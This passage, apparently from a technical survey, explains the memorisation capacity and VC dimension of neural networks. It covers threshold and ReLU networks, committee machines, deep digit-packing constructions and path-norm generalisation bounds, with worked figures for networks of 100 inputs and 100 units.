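Maass's proof needs the second hidden layer for the readout. Sakurai proved the corresponding result for one hidden layer in 1993, and it requires real-valued inputs. Anthony and Bartlett state it for d ≥ 3 and k up to 2^(d/2−2). Sakurai's *Tight Bounds for the VC-Dimension of Piecewise Polynomial Networks* reports a lower bound of roughly ½W log₂ k and an upper bound of roughly W log₂ k for threshold networks. The VC dimension therefore does grow as W log k, and for large networks only a factor of two remains unresolved. If the lower-bound formula already held at d = k = 100, it would give about 34,000 points, more than three times the memorisation capacity.

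### Where the logarithm comes from

Baldi and Vershynin (2019), in *The Capacity of Feedforward Neural Networks*, measure a network's capacity by the logarithm of the number of functions it can compute, which is the number of bits that training can store in it. A neuron with d ≥ 4 inputs can label m points in at most m^d ways, so each weight can hold up to about log₂ m bits, or more precisely about log₂(em/d). With 117,000 points and 100 inputs, the more precise limit is 11.6 bits, and it rises with the number of points. Their bound for the network with 100 hidden units on all 2^100 binary inputs is 1,010,000 bits, or 99 per parameter.

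Shattering m points takes m bits, one for each label. If each weight contributes log₂(em/d) bits, the network can shatter at most about W log₂(em/d) points. At that number of points, m/d is about k·log₂(em/d), so log₂(m/d) is log₂ k plus a term that grows much more slowly, which gives the log k in the VC bound.

A single neuron can produce the same number of labellings on every set of n points in general position. The hidden layer can therefore also produce the same number of output combinations on every such set, about 2^90,000 for n = 20,002 and d = k = 100. The sets differ in how many of these combinations give different labellings once the output unit has processed them.

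On the curve (t, t², …, t^d) nearly all of the combinations are redundant. Kowalczyk proves that the network can produce exactly those labellings that change at most kd times along the curve, and the number of these is

2[C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, kd)].

That is Cover's count for a single neuron with kd inputs, and it contains no logarithm. At 20,002 points it equals 2^20,001, which is half of all labellings. Kowalczyk also shows that the count doesn't change when the points move, as long as they never pass through an alignment. Random points from a continuous density therefore have a positive probability of forming an arrangement with the same count.

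A capacity defined by what the network can do with probability 1 therefore lies between kd+1 and 2(kd+1). For wide networks this is below the VC dimension, whereas Cover's capacity for a single neuron is twice the VC dimension. The result does not settle what happens on typical points, because the arrangements that resemble the curve may be extremely rare.

### Committee machines and random data

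Physicists have studied typical points in a simplified network, the committee machine. It has an odd number k of hidden units, each of which outputs +1 or −1, and the network returns the majority vote. Only the hidden units' weights can change, and there are no biases. In the fully connected version, every unit sees all d inputs, so there are kd weights. In the tree version, each unit sees its own block of d/k inputs, so there are d weights whatever k is. Results on the storage capacity of trees are ratios N/d, for Gaussian inputs and fixed k.

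Mitchison and Durbin's 1989 upper bound extends Cover's argument. Each unit of the tree can produce L(N, d/k) labellings, so the k units together have at most L(N, d/k)^k combinations of outputs. To fit a typical labelling, this number must be at least about 2^N. With α = N/d and H the entropy in bits, as in the previous section, the two are equal when

k·H(1/(kα)) = 1.

The solution is α = 2 for one unit, 5.421 for three and 6.425 for five. For 101 units it is about 11.6, and it continues to grow like log₂ k. The fully connected committee satisfies the same equation if α is the number of examples per weight, N/(kd). *Solution Space and Storage Capacity of Fully Connected Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Nishiyama and Ohzeki, 2024) also defines capacity per parameter.

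This bound counts combinations of hidden outputs separately even when they lead to the same vote. *Capacity of the treelike sign perceptrons neural networks with one hidden layer* (Stojnic, 2023) proves a tighter bound for small committees by comparing two random optimisation problems. The upper limit on α is 1 divided by the average squared distance from a point with k independent Gaussian coordinates to the nearest point whose signs give the correct vote.

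For a single unit that should output +, the distance is zero half the time, and otherwise it is the absolute value of the Gaussian number. The average squared distance is 1/2, which gives the correct limit of 2. With three units, the vote is already correct with probability 4/8. With probability 3/8 one unit has to change sign, and the smaller of the two candidates' squared distances is 1 − 2/π, or 0.363, on average. With probability 1/8 all three signs are wrong, and the two smallest squared distances add up to 0.897 on average. The overall average is 0.248, which gives a limit of 4.025. For five units Stojnic obtains 5.769.

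These limits coincide with the predictions of the replica method in its simplest form, which assumes replica symmetry, meaning that all pairs of randomly chosen solutions are about equally alike. This assumption fails when the solutions split into separate clusters. Stojnic notes that for wide committees the symmetric prediction rises above the counting bound and so cannot be correct. Replica calculations that allow one level of clustering give lower capacities, but these are not proved, and the proved results remain upper limits. Stojnic's limit is the tighter one for committees of up to five units, and the counting bound is tighter for wider committees.

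The distance formula also works for other activations. *Fixed width treelike neural networks capacity analysis* applies it to trees in which half of the hidden units have output weight +1 and half have −1. With two ReLU units, the output is correct if the positive unit's value is at least the negative unit's. Averaging the squared distance over all directions in the plane gives a limit of 8π/(3π − 2√2), about 3.810. A refined version of the method improves some of the other limits and puts the one for four ReLU units slightly below the 3.11 quoted earlier.

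| Hidden units in the tree | Proved upper limit on N/d |
|---|---|
| Linear, any number | 2 (exact) |
| Sign, 3 | 4.025 |
| Sign, 5 | 5.769 |
| Quadratic, 2 | 4.065 |
| Quadratic, 4 | 3.657 |
| ReLU, 2 | 3.810 |
| ReLU, 4 | 3.066 |

A hidden layer of linear units does not raise the limit, because a sum of linear functions is linear and the tree is equivalent to a single neuron. For quadratic and ReLU units, the limit is highest with two hidden units and then decreases towards a constant as the tree gets wider. The constants agree closely with replica predictions for infinite width. Since every tree has d weights, dividing them among more than two ReLU units does not increase the number of random examples the tree can store.

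Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021) find with replica calculations that as the tree gets wider, its capacity goes to infinity if the units are signs but stays finite if they are ReLUs. A wide enough tree of sign units is therefore predicted to store more than any fixed number of random examples per weight, though the counting bound allows this number to grow no faster than log₂ k. The proven bounds on capacity are far apart. For the full threshold network with d = k = 100, Baum's construction fits random labels on 10,001 Gaussian points, and counting the possible labellings shows that the network almost certainly cannot fit random labels on more than about 117,000.

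## One hidden layer of ReLU units

A threshold unit only switches on or off, but the weights of a ReLU, max(0, t), also determine how much it contributes once it is on. If we replace the 100 threshold units of the previous section with ReLUs, the network still has 10,201 parameters. It can fit any real-valued labels, not just + and −, on any 5,050 points in general position, but it cannot do this for more than 10,101 points. Its VC dimension is at most about 178,000, and the guarantee for a perfect fit is vacuous until there are about 451,000 examples.

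### Counting regions of parameter space

For threshold units, Baum and Haussler multiplied the number of labellings that each unit can produce. This doesn't work for ReLUs, because a ReLU has infinitely many possible outputs. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, instead fix the m inputs and treat the parameters as the variables. Their main tool is a lemma due to Hugh Warren. If s polynomials have degree at most D and depend on n variables, with s ≥ n, then their signs can take at most

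2(2esD/n)^n

combinations. For one hidden layer the proof has three steps.

1. Hidden unit j is on for input x_i if w_j·x_i + b_j is positive. There are mk such expressions, one for each pair of a unit and an input, and each is linear in the k(d+1) hidden weights and biases. By Warren's lemma, the pattern of which units are on for which inputs can take at most 2(2em/(d+1))^(k(d+1)) forms. Each form corresponds to a region of parameter space.
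2. Within one region, every ReLU is either zero or equal to its argument on each input. The output f(x_i) is therefore c plus the sum of a_j(w_j·x_i + b_j) over the units that are on. This is a polynomial of degree 2 in the W parameters, so the m outputs have at most 2(4em/W)^W combinations of signs.
3. Multiplying the number of regions by the number of sign combinations in each region gives

Π(m) ≤ 4 · (2em/(d+1))^(k(d+1)) · (4em/W)^W.

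In a threshold network, the output unit receives only zeros and ones, so only its own k+1 parameters affect the output once the pattern is fixed. With ReLUs, all W parameters still affect the output within a region. The bound therefore counts each hidden weight twice, once for the pattern and once for the output.

For d = k = 100, the right-hand side is smaller than 2^m once m exceeds about 217,000, so the network cannot shatter more points than that. The general formula of Bartlett and colleagues simplifies the product further and gives a bound of 270,000.

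In deeper networks, a parameter affects the activation patterns of all later layers, so under the same argument it contributes once for each of them. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers lies between c·WL log(W/L) and C·WL log W, for some constants c and C. At any fixed depth, the upper bound is of order W log W.

Their lower bound uses networks with at least eight layers, so it does not apply to shallow networks. However, the difference of two steep, parallel ReLUs acts as a threshold on any finite set of points, so k ReLUs can do whatever k/2 threshold units can on such a set. Sakurai's result for threshold networks then gives a lower bound of roughly ¼W log₂ k for large shallow ReLU networks.

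### A sharper count for 100 units

Two changes improve the upper bound for a shallow network. A ReLU satisfies σ(λt) = λσ(t) for every positive λ, so we can move the size of each output weight into the unit's input weights and leave an output weight of +1 or −1. Within a region, the output is then linear in the remaining k(d+1)+1 numbers, which are the hidden weights, the hidden biases and the output bias. We can also replace Warren's lemma with Cover's exact count L(m, n) for a neuron with n free weights. The order of the units doesn't matter, so there are only k+1 choices of output signs, and

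Π(m) ≤ (k+1) · L(m, d+1)^k · L(m, k(d+1)+1).

For d = k = 100 this lowers the upper bound on the VC dimension to about 178,000.

The same expression gives the guarantee for networks that fit all their training data. The 95%-confidence bound on test error falls below 100% at about 451,000 examples. It is 91% at 500,000 examples, 50% at a million and 10% at about six million. With the product from Warren's lemma, the bound falls below 100% only at about 526,000 examples.

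Above 178,000 examples, the network almost certainly cannot fit random labels. As with a single neuron, there is therefore a range of sample sizes in which a perfect fit is strong evidence that the labels follow a rule but does not guarantee that the network will generalise.

### Fitting real-valued labels

Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020) show in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* that N hidden units can fit any real labels on any N distinct points, as long as the activation is not a polynomial. A unit's outputs on the N points form a vector, and the vectors of all possible units span the whole N-dimensional space. Some N of these vectors therefore form a basis, so a network with the corresponding N units can produce any labels with suitable output weights.

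Along a line, the output of one hidden layer of k ReLUs is a piecewise linear function with at most k bends, so it changes sign at most k+1 times. A network with 100 units therefore cannot fit alternating labels on 103 points on that line.

In general position, one unit can serve many points. Bubeck and colleagues fit d points at a time with four ReLUs:

1. Take d points and the hyperplane u·x + b = 0 through them, which misses all the other points.
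2. Choose v and c such that v·x + c equals the label at each of the d points.
3. Combine two ReLUs into [σ(u·x + b + τ + δ(v·x + c)) − σ(u·x + b + τ)]/δ. If δ is small enough, this equals v·x + c at the data points where u·x + b + τ is positive, and 0 at those where it is negative. Bubeck and colleagues call this pair a derivative neuron.
4. Subtract a second pair with −τ in place of τ. If τ is small enough, the difference is v·x + c at the d chosen points and 0 at all the others.

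This construction fits any real labels on N points in d dimensions with 4⌈N/d⌉ units, so when d = 100, 100 units can fit 2,500 points. It uses small values of δ, which require very large weights.

Nested half-spaces double the number of points a network can fit. The construction sorts the points along a direction on which their projections are all distinct, then divides the list into groups of d+1. Each group gets one derivative neuron that is on for that group and all later ones, and off for all earlier ones. The neuron for group 1 can produce any labels there, because d+1 points in general position do not lie on one hyperplane. The neuron for group 2 then corrects the output on group 2 without affecting group 1, and so on. Each group uses two ReLUs, so when d = 100, 100 units can fit any real labels on any 50 · 101 = 5,050 points in general position.

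Counting parameters gives an upper limit on the real-label capacity. After rescaling, the network has 10,101 adjustable parameters. For each activation pattern and each choice of output signs, the list of N outputs depends linearly on these parameters, so it lies in a subspace of dimension at most 10,101. There are only finitely many such subspaces, so they cannot fill the N-dimensional space of possible labels when N exceeds 10,101. The capacity of this network is therefore between 5,050 and 10,101 points.

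### Smooth activations

Sigmoid units never output exactly zero, so correcting the network's output on one group would change it on the others. *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations* (Madden and Thrampoulidis, 2024) uses derivatives instead.

They start with a network of k/2 units and write F(w) for the list of its N outputs, as a function of its hidden weights w. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of these outputs, with N rows and kd/2 columns. If its rank is N at some w₀, small changes in the weights can move the outputs in any direction. For any target labels y, there are then a positive ε and weights w near w₀ with

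F(w) = F(w₀) + ε(y − F(w₀)).

Solving for y gives

y = (1/ε)F(w) − ((1−ε)/ε)F(w₀).

The right-hand side is a network with k units that fits the labels exactly. Half of the units have weights w and the other half have weights w₀.

The last step is to show that the Jacobian has rank N for almost all inputs. The rank is below N only if every N by N subdeterminant is zero. If the activation has a power series, so do these determinants, and a power series that isn't identically zero vanishes only on a set of volume zero. Madden and Thrampoulidis show that at least one of the determinants has a nonzero coefficient when kd/2 ≥ N. With d = k = 100, the network can therefore fit any real labels on almost every set of 5,000 points. To check a particular data set, one can compute the rank of the Jacobian at random weights.

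The theorem requires the activation to have a power series around at least one point. If the activation is a polynomial there, the polynomial must also have enough terms. The cube function has enough for up to 171,700 points in 100 dimensions. But a ReLU is a straight line near every point except 0, and for a straight line the condition allows only N ≤ d. For ReLUs we therefore need constructions like the nested half-spaces.

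For continuously differentiable activations, Madden and Thrampoulidis also prove that a network without an output bias cannot fit every choice of real labels on more than k(d+2) points, here 10,200. This is because, by Sard's theorem, a smooth map from fewer than N parameters covers only a set of volume zero in N dimensions. The lower limit of kd/2 is therefore optimal up to a factor of 2(1 + 2/d), or 2.04 for 100 inputs.

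### Binary labels on every set of points

Binary labels are easier to fit because only the sign of the output matters. Three ReLUs with parallel weight vectors can form a tent, a function that rises from 0 to a peak and falls back to 0. A narrow tent can replace a slab in Baum's construction and cover d points that have the rarer label. When d = 100, a network with 100 units can form 33 tents, which cover 3,300 points. At most 3,300 of any 6,601 points have the rarer label, so the network can fit every binary labelling of any 6,601 points in general position.

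Counting parameters gives no direct limit here, because a network can shatter more points than it has parameters. Sontag and Sussmann (1997) recount in *Mathematical Theory of Neural Networks* how a limit was found. Sontag had helped show that the VC dimension of some networks with continuous activations grows like the square of the number of weights. At the end of a talk on this result at the 1995 NIPS conference, an audience member asked whether the sets that such networks shatter might all be special in some way.

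*Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k-1)/2 Parameters* (Sontag, 1997) proves that, for networks with n parameters and suitable analytic activations, there is a nonempty open set of samples of 2n+2 points, none of which the network can shatter. Because the set is open, moving every point slightly does not help, so these samples include points in general position. The abstract mentions a slightly weaker result for piecewise-analytic functions. For piecewise polynomial activations, which include the ReLU, *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Siegel, 2023) states that at least (N−1)/2 parameters are needed for N points. The ReLU network with 10,201 parameters therefore has a memorisation capacity of at most 20,403.

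Siegel's own proof places the points on a line. The same argument works on the curve (t, t², …, t^d), where any set of points is in general position:

1. Choose T points along the curve and group neighbours into T/2 pairs. Suppose that the network can shatter every set of N of these points, where N is even.
2. For every choice of N/2 pairs, some setting of the weights then gives the first point of each chosen pair the label + and the second the label −. The number of such choices grows like T^(N/2).
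3. Along the curve, the output of the network is a piecewise polynomial with at most kd+1 pieces of degree at most d. It can change sign only about (kd+1)d times, or about a million times here. One labelling therefore accounts for only a limited number of choices, however large T is, so the number of labellings that the network can produce must also grow at least like T^(N/2).
4. By Warren's lemma, applied to all the parameters at once, the number of labellings is at most a constant times T^W.

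For very large T this is possible only if N/2 ≤ W, so the network cannot shatter every set of 2W+2 points.

The constant in step 4 is enormous, since a single input has up to 2^k activation patterns. The argument therefore works only when T is extremely large, and the points that the network cannot shatter may be extremely close together. Siegel makes this quantitative by proving that a ReLU network of any depth needs at least N/6 parameters to shatter every set of N points in the unit ball that are at least δ apart, if δ is below e^(−cN) for some constant c. When the points are farther apart, deep networks can memorise them with far fewer parameters than points.

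### The range between the limits

With random labels, a ReLU network can fit more points than the worst-case constructions guarantee. We can use nested half-spaces again, but extend each group for as long as one hyperplane can separate its + and − labels. Cover's result for random labels implies that a group contains 2(d+1) = 202 points on average. Fifty groups contain about 10,100 points, with a standard deviation of about 100. A network with 100 ReLUs can therefore fit random labels on 9,900 points in general position with probability about 98%.

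A network with 100 hidden ReLUs can shatter some sets of 10,001 points. One such set has 100 points on the flat side of each of 100 separate caps of a ball, and one more point at the centre. Each cap has its own ReLU, which can pick out any subset of the cap's points with a slight tilt of its hyperplane. The output bias determines the label of the central point.

The limits for d = k = 100 are as follows:

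| What the network has to fit | Possible up to | Impossible above |
|---|---|---|
| Any real labels, every set in general position | 5,050 | 10,101 |
| Any binary labels, every set in general position | 6,601 | 20,403 |
| Random binary labels, with high probability | 9,900 | about 178,000 |
| Any binary labels, at least one set | 10,001 | about 178,000 |

The upper and lower limits differ by a factor of two or three when a network must fit the labels on every set of points, and by a factor of 18 for random labels and for the VC dimension. The upper bound of 178,000 allows about 17.6 points per parameter. Of these, log₂ k accounts for 6.6, and the rest comes from constants and from terms that grow like log log k. Some of the excess comes from the proof, which combines every activation pattern with every linear function of the weights, although only some weights produce a given pattern.

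For very wide networks these extra terms matter less, and the upper bound approaches W log₂ k. This is four times the lower bound from Sakurai's result, so the logarithmic factor is necessary and only the constant is unknown.

Rademacher complexity would not give a small guarantee either. Suppose there are 500,000 examples with Gaussian inputs and coin-flip labels. Nested half-spaces divide them into 50 groups of 10,000, and the network can apply a different linear rule to each group. Using Hebb's rule on each group gives a Rademacher complexity of at least 0.08, as it did for a single neuron with 10,000 examples. The resulting guarantee is at least 8%, while the growth-function bound is 91%. It is unknown how much of this difference a better proof could remove.

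Recent work has focused on other versions of the problem. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* studies the trade-off between width and depth. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) studies how many parameters a network needs to give the same label to a whole ball around each training point. When the balls are nearly as large as the spacing of the points allows, networks of any depth need at least order √(Nd) parameters. The proof shows that such a network must shatter a set of order Nd points. Neither result tightens the limits in the table.

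### Data that form clusters

Real data are rarely as hard to fit as these limits assume. Suppose we can divide the positive points into M groups, each of which has a hyperplane separating it from all the negative points. Then M ReLUs are enough, however many points the groups contain, because we can use one ReLU per group that is positive on that group and zero on every negative point.

Dirksen, Finke and Genzel (2023), in *Memorization With Neural Nets*, prove a general result of this kind for threshold networks with two hidden layers. They cover each class with balls centred at data points. The radius of a ball may be at most a fraction of the distance from its centre to the nearest centre of the other class, and the fraction shrinks slightly as that distance gets smaller. A few large balls can therefore cover the regions far from the boundary between the classes, and small ones are necessary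 only near it. If the negative class needs M⁻ balls and the positive class M⁺, a randomised algorithm finds, with high probability and in polynomial time, a network that fits all the data with a number of units of order

M⁻ + (R/δ)·log(2M⁻M⁺) + Rω.

Here R is the radius of a ball that contains all the data, δ is the smallest distance between centres of opposite classes, and ω measures how widely the points spread within the balls. The number of examples does not appear, and the result holds even for infinite sets. The dependence is linear in M⁻ but only logarithmic in M⁺, so it is better to treat the class that needs fewer balls as the negative class.

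With arbitrary labels, every point may need its own ball. The number of units is then at least of the order of the number of negative points, which is worse than Baum's N/d. Dirksen and colleagues show that the linear dependence on M⁻ comes from their algorithm, not their proof, and leave open whether a modified algorithm could match the best worst-case constructions.

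## Narrow deep networks that memorise with few parameters

A shallow network needs roughly one parameter for every example it memorises. Even on the most favourable set of points, the number of examples per parameter grows only like log k. A deep network, which has many hidden layers, can need far fewer parameters. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) proves that a ReLU network with 12 units per layer can fit any labels on N points with about √N parameters, provided the points are not too close together.

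### Packing the data into digits

Suppose the N points lie in a ball of radius r in d dimensions, any two are at least δ apart, and each has one of C labels. The construction has three stages.

1. Project the points onto a line. A random direction is unlikely to shrink the distance between a given pair by more than a factor of about N²√d, and there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so some direction works for all of them. One unit computes this projection and scales it so that neighbouring points are at least 2 apart. Each point is now a number between 0 and R = 10rN²√(πd)/δ, and no two have the same whole-number part.
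2. Sort these numbers and divide them into m blocks of n. For each block, write the whole-number parts of its n points one after another in binary, which gives one very long number u. Do the same with the labels to get a second number, w. The network stores u and w in its weights. It checks the blocks in sequence, using about three layers for each, and passes on the u and w of the block that contains the input.
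3. Extract the stored positions from u one at a time and compare each with the input. When one matches, output the label at the same place in w.

The third stage uses the triangle function, which rises from 0 to 1 on [0, 1/2] and falls back to 0 on [1/2, 1]. Applying it i times gives a zigzag with 2^i straight pieces. The i-th binary digit of a number is 0 where the zigzag rises and 1 where it falls, so the network can find the digit by evaluating the zigzag at two very close points. Each further digit takes three more layers of constant width. A shallow ReLU network would need 2^i − 1 units to produce the same zigzag, one for each bend.

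The second stage takes about 3m layers. The third takes about 3n·log₂R layers if the labels are shorter than the positions. Since mn = N, the total depth is smallest when the two stages are equally deep, which makes it of order √(N log R). The number of parameters grows at the same rate because the width is constant.

### What the construction costs

As an example, we take a million points in 100 dimensions, with two possible labels, r = 1 and δ = 0.1. R is then about 1.8·10^15, so each position takes 51 binary digits. The best division is into about 7,200 blocks of 139 points, which gives a network of about 43,000 layers. If we count every connection between neighbouring layers, the network has 6.7 million parameters, while Baum's shallow threshold network needs about a million for the same number of points in general position. By this count, the deep network has fewer parameters than examples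 only when there are more than about 56 million examples. Vardi and colleagues count only non-zero weights and chose a simple construction over one with small constants, so the true crossover comes at fewer examples.

The growth rate is nearly the best possible. A ReLU network with W parameters has a VC dimension of at most order W², whatever its depth, so memorising N points takes at least order √N parameters. The construction uses only about √(log N) times this lower bound when R and the number of labels grow no faster than a power of N.

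Sontag's theorem, by contrast, limits the memorisation capacity of a ReLU network with W parameters to 2W+1, even if the network is deep. The construction is consistent with this limit because the point sets that small networks cannot memorise contain points extremely close together, which the construction excludes. The spacing δ affects the network's size through the number of digits per position. If the points are only e^(−N) apart, each position takes more than N digits, and the network needs more than N layers. Siegel's lower bound of N/6 parameters applies at such spacings.

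Real data are usually well separated in this sense. *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) measures separation by Δ, the ratio of the largest distance between two points to the smallest. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so two different images are at least 1 apart, and log₂Δ is below 17 for ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs.

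Park and colleagues reduced the number of parameters needed to memorise N points to order N^(2/3) and showed that a width of 3 is enough. By their calculation, 0.7 million parameters are enough to memorise a million ImageNet images with 1,000 classes. Vardi and colleagues then reduced this to order √N by packing the positions of the points into the weights as well.

### Where the information is stored

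Shattering N points takes at least N bits, so a network with W parameters of B bits each can do it only if WB is at least N. With 32-bit weights, a network of any depth therefore needs at least 31,250 parameters to be able to memorise any binary labelling of a million points.

A network with only about √N parameters must store about √N bits in each. In the example, the packed numbers have up to 7,100 binary digits, whereas a standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant ones. The packed numbers contain 52 million digits in total, 51 million for the positions and one million for the labels. Even with few parameters, the network stores at least as much information as a table of the data.

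Vardi and colleagues also prove that the trade-off holds between these extremes. A network with weights of about B bits, for any B up to √N, needs N/B parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The construction divides the data into N/B² groups of B² points, builds a small memorising network for each group, and runs these networks in sequence. Each network adds 0 to the output for points outside its own group.

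### Trading width for depth

For a depth of about L, Vardi and colleagues use the same division with networks placed side by side. They use N/L² narrow networks, each memorising L² points. This takes about N/L parameters in total, so the saving disappears at constant depth. The upper bound of Bartlett and colleagues on the VC dimension of networks with L layers shows that this count is also optimal up to logarithmic factors.

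*Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* gives a more flexible trade-off. In this paragraph and the next, W stands for the width, not the number of parameters. For a fixed input dimension, the paper constructs memorising networks with

W²L² log W of order N(log(1/δ) + log C).

The formula expresses N as the number of blocks of points the network can select from, times the number of points it can search in each block. A network of width W and depth L can represent a function on a line with about W²L straight pieces, so it can select one of about W²L blocks. It can also extract about log₂W digits per layer, whereas a network of constant width extracts only a constant number. If each point takes T digits, where T is of order log(1/δ) + log C, L layers can search a block of about (L log W)/T points.

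Doubling the width roughly halves the depth needed, but it also roughly doubles the number of parameters, which is about W²L. The narrowest networks therefore use the fewest parameters. The paper also proves lower bounds on W²L². These match the construction if the number of labels grows like a power of N and the network is wide enough. For two labels, they differ from it by a logarithmic factor.

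Digit-packing depends on having finitely many possible labels. To fit arbitrary real labels exactly, a network of any depth needs at least N parameters, by much the same dimension-counting argument as for shallow ReLU networks. If an error of ε is acceptable, we can round the labels to about 1/ε values and pack these.

### Sources on which every narrow network fails

A network that can fit any labels may still generalise when the labels follow a rule. *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies this for inputs in the unit cube with two labels, where inputs with opposite labels are at least some distance c apart. Some such condition is necessary, because if the positive inputs are random irrational numbers and the negative ones are random rational numbers, no network is right more than half the time. The condition also excludes noisy labels, because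 the same input can never occur with both labels.

Yu and colleagues prove that for every width w there is a data source with more than w input dimensions on which no network of width w has an accuracy above 51%, regardless of its depth or how much data it has fitted. The proof uses only the first layer, whose w units compute w weighted sums of the input. Two inputs with the same sums produce the same output.

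For the source, they choose a ball of radius 1 for the positive points and a surrounding shell, between the radii 2^(1/d) and 3^(1/d), for the negative ones, all scaled down to fit into the cube. The ball and the shell have the same volume, so both labels are equally likely. All inputs with the same w sums form a slice with d−w dimensions, and the network gives the whole slice a single label. On the slice through the centre, the volume of the shell's part is 3^(1−w/d) − 2^(1−w/d) times that of the ball's part, and on every other slice through the ball this ratio is larger. The network must get one of the two parts wrong on each slice, so its error is at least

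½(3^(1−w/d) − 2^(1−w/d)).

Yu and colleagues apply this with about 1,100 inputs per unit, but their argument already gives an error of 49% at 100 inputs per unit, 41% at ten and 16% at two. For a network of width 12 on 784-pixel images, the minimum error is 48.6%. The construction of Vardi and colleagues has a single unit in its first layer, so with 100 inputs it does little better than guessing on this source, even though it fits every training example.

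The source is artificial. With 100 inputs, the inner edge of the shell is only 0.7% farther from the centre than the surface of the ball, and the label depends on all the inputs equally. If the label depends on only a few directions, a narrow first layer can preserve all the information needed to predict it. The theorem therefore shows that no fixed width is enough for every source, but it does not imply that narrow networks fail on a particular data set.

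### A lookup table that is wrong everywhere else

Another result of Yu and colleagues applies to nearly all sources, but it shows only that some network fitting the sample generalises badly. If the probability density of the inputs is bounded, so that no small region contains much of the probability, then for every sample of N examples, some network with about √N parameters (up to logarithms and a term for the input dimension) fits the sample but has an accuracy of at most 51%.

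The network is a variant of the digit-packing construction that stores only the training points with one of the labels, say +. It outputs + if the projected input is close to a stored point and − otherwise. Training points labelled − are never close enough to a stored point to cause a mistake.

To make the network fail on new data, Yu and colleagues choose a projection that puts less than 1% of new inputs near any training point. One label accounts for at least half of the remaining inputs. The network stores the training points with that label and gives the opposite label to everything else, so it gets about half of all new inputs wrong.

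Between two neighbouring blocks, the output of the second stage passes continuously from one packed number to the next, and the digits of the intermediate values are meaningless. In their proof, Yu and colleagues therefore make these transitions steep enough that fewer than 0.1% of new inputs fall into them.

The learner in the first section that placed a tiny interval around each positive example failed in the same way. Here the class of networks grows with the sample, so more data never rules out the lookup table. No guarantee that covers every memorising network of this size can fall below 49%. However, the theorem does not show that training would find such a network. Vardi and colleagues left open whether standard training can fit N examples with far fewer than N parameters.

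### The smallest networks that fit the data

A source with a gap between its classes also has memorising networks whose size does not depend on N. Yu and colleagues choose training points more than c/3 apart so that every other training point lies within c/3 of one of them. Only a limited number of such points fit into the cube. A network that outputs each chosen point's label throughout the ball of radius c/3 around it fits the whole sample. *The Cost of Robustness* shows that fitting balls requires no more parameters than fitting points if the balls are small compared with the spacing, but requires more as the balls grow.

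Let P be the smallest number of parameters that suffices to memorise any sample from the source. Yu and colleagues prove that any algorithm that always returns a memorising network with at most P parameters generalises once the number of examples N is of order P²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the target error. This follows from uniform convergence, because networks with at most P parameters have VC dimension at most of order P² log P. The guarantee applies only when there are more examples than parameters, so these networks are not overparameterised.

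The lower bound uses sources with no pattern to learn, made of M equally likely points that are at least c apart, each labelled by a coin flip. Digit-packing fits any such labelling with about √M parameters, so M is at least of order P², up to logarithms. After M/2 examples, a learner has seen at most half of the points and can only guess the labels of the others, so its error is at least 25% on average. A learner that must succeed on every source with a given P therefore needs about P² examples. The 2^d corners of the cube are at least 1 apart, so for some sources the number of examples must grow exponentially with the input dimension d.

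For an individual data source, P² can greatly overestimate the number of examples needed. If a hyperplane separates the two classes in 100 dimensions, one hidden ReLU is enough, and P is 103. Yu and colleagues prove that networks of width 1 can fit only linearly separable data, so the relevant VC dimension is 101, far below 103², and the number of examples needed is proportional to 101.

Finding the smallest networks is also hard. Yu and colleagues convert a logical formula with d variables into labelled points that a network with d+8 parameters can fit if and only if some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. Therefore, unless the complexity classes P and NP are equal, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a memorising network of minimum size.

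They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that generalises but uses many more parameters, of order N²d. It covers the training points with convex sets that each contain points of only one label, and builds a network whose sign is constant on each set. The number of examples it needs depends on how many balls it takes to cover the source, each with a radius just under a third of the distance from its centre to the nearest point with the opposite label. This number can be exponential in d. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the algorithm is less accurate on new images than a network trained by gradient descent.

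Park and colleagues compared deep, narrow networks with wide, shallow ones in training experiments. With a similar number of parameters, the deep networks often fitted the training data better, but the shallow ones often generalised better when the training accuracy was the same.

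## Shallow networks with small weights

The guarantees so far weaken with each added parameter, however small the weights are, and the theory behind them suggests that the number of examples should grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters. *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (Bartlett, 1998) shows that this is unnecessary for a large network with small weights and a small squared error on its training data, because its error on new data depends on the size of the weights. The conference version (Bartlett, 1996) treats sigmoid units whose incoming weights have absolute values adding up to at most A. With one hidden layer, the test error approaches an estimate computed from the training data at a rate of order (cA)³√(log d/N), where c is a constant, and this rate does not depend on the number of hidden units.

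For ReLUs there is a simpler bound with a short proof. It also gives a memorisation limit in terms of the size of the weights.

### The path norm bound

The path norm of a shallow network without biases is

B = |a₁||w₁| + … + |a_k||w_k|,

where |w_j| is the length of the weight vector of unit j. Doubling a ReLU's input weights and halving its output weight changes neither the network's function nor its path norm.

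In *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, Lei and Xie (2026) outline how to bound the Rademacher complexity of the class of networks of any width with path norm at most B, given N inputs of length 1. The full argument has five steps.

1. Rescale each unit. Since σ(λt) = λσ(t) for positive λ, the output is the sum of a_j|w_j|σ(u_j·x), where u_j has the direction of w_j and length 1.
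2. Pull out the path norm. For coin flips s₁, …, s_N, let Z(u) be the sum of s_iσ(u·x_i) over the examples. The quantity to maximise, s₁f(x₁) + … + s_Nf(x_N), is then the sum of a_j|w_j|Z(u_j) over the units. It is at most B times the largest |Z(u)| over all vectors u of length at most 1.
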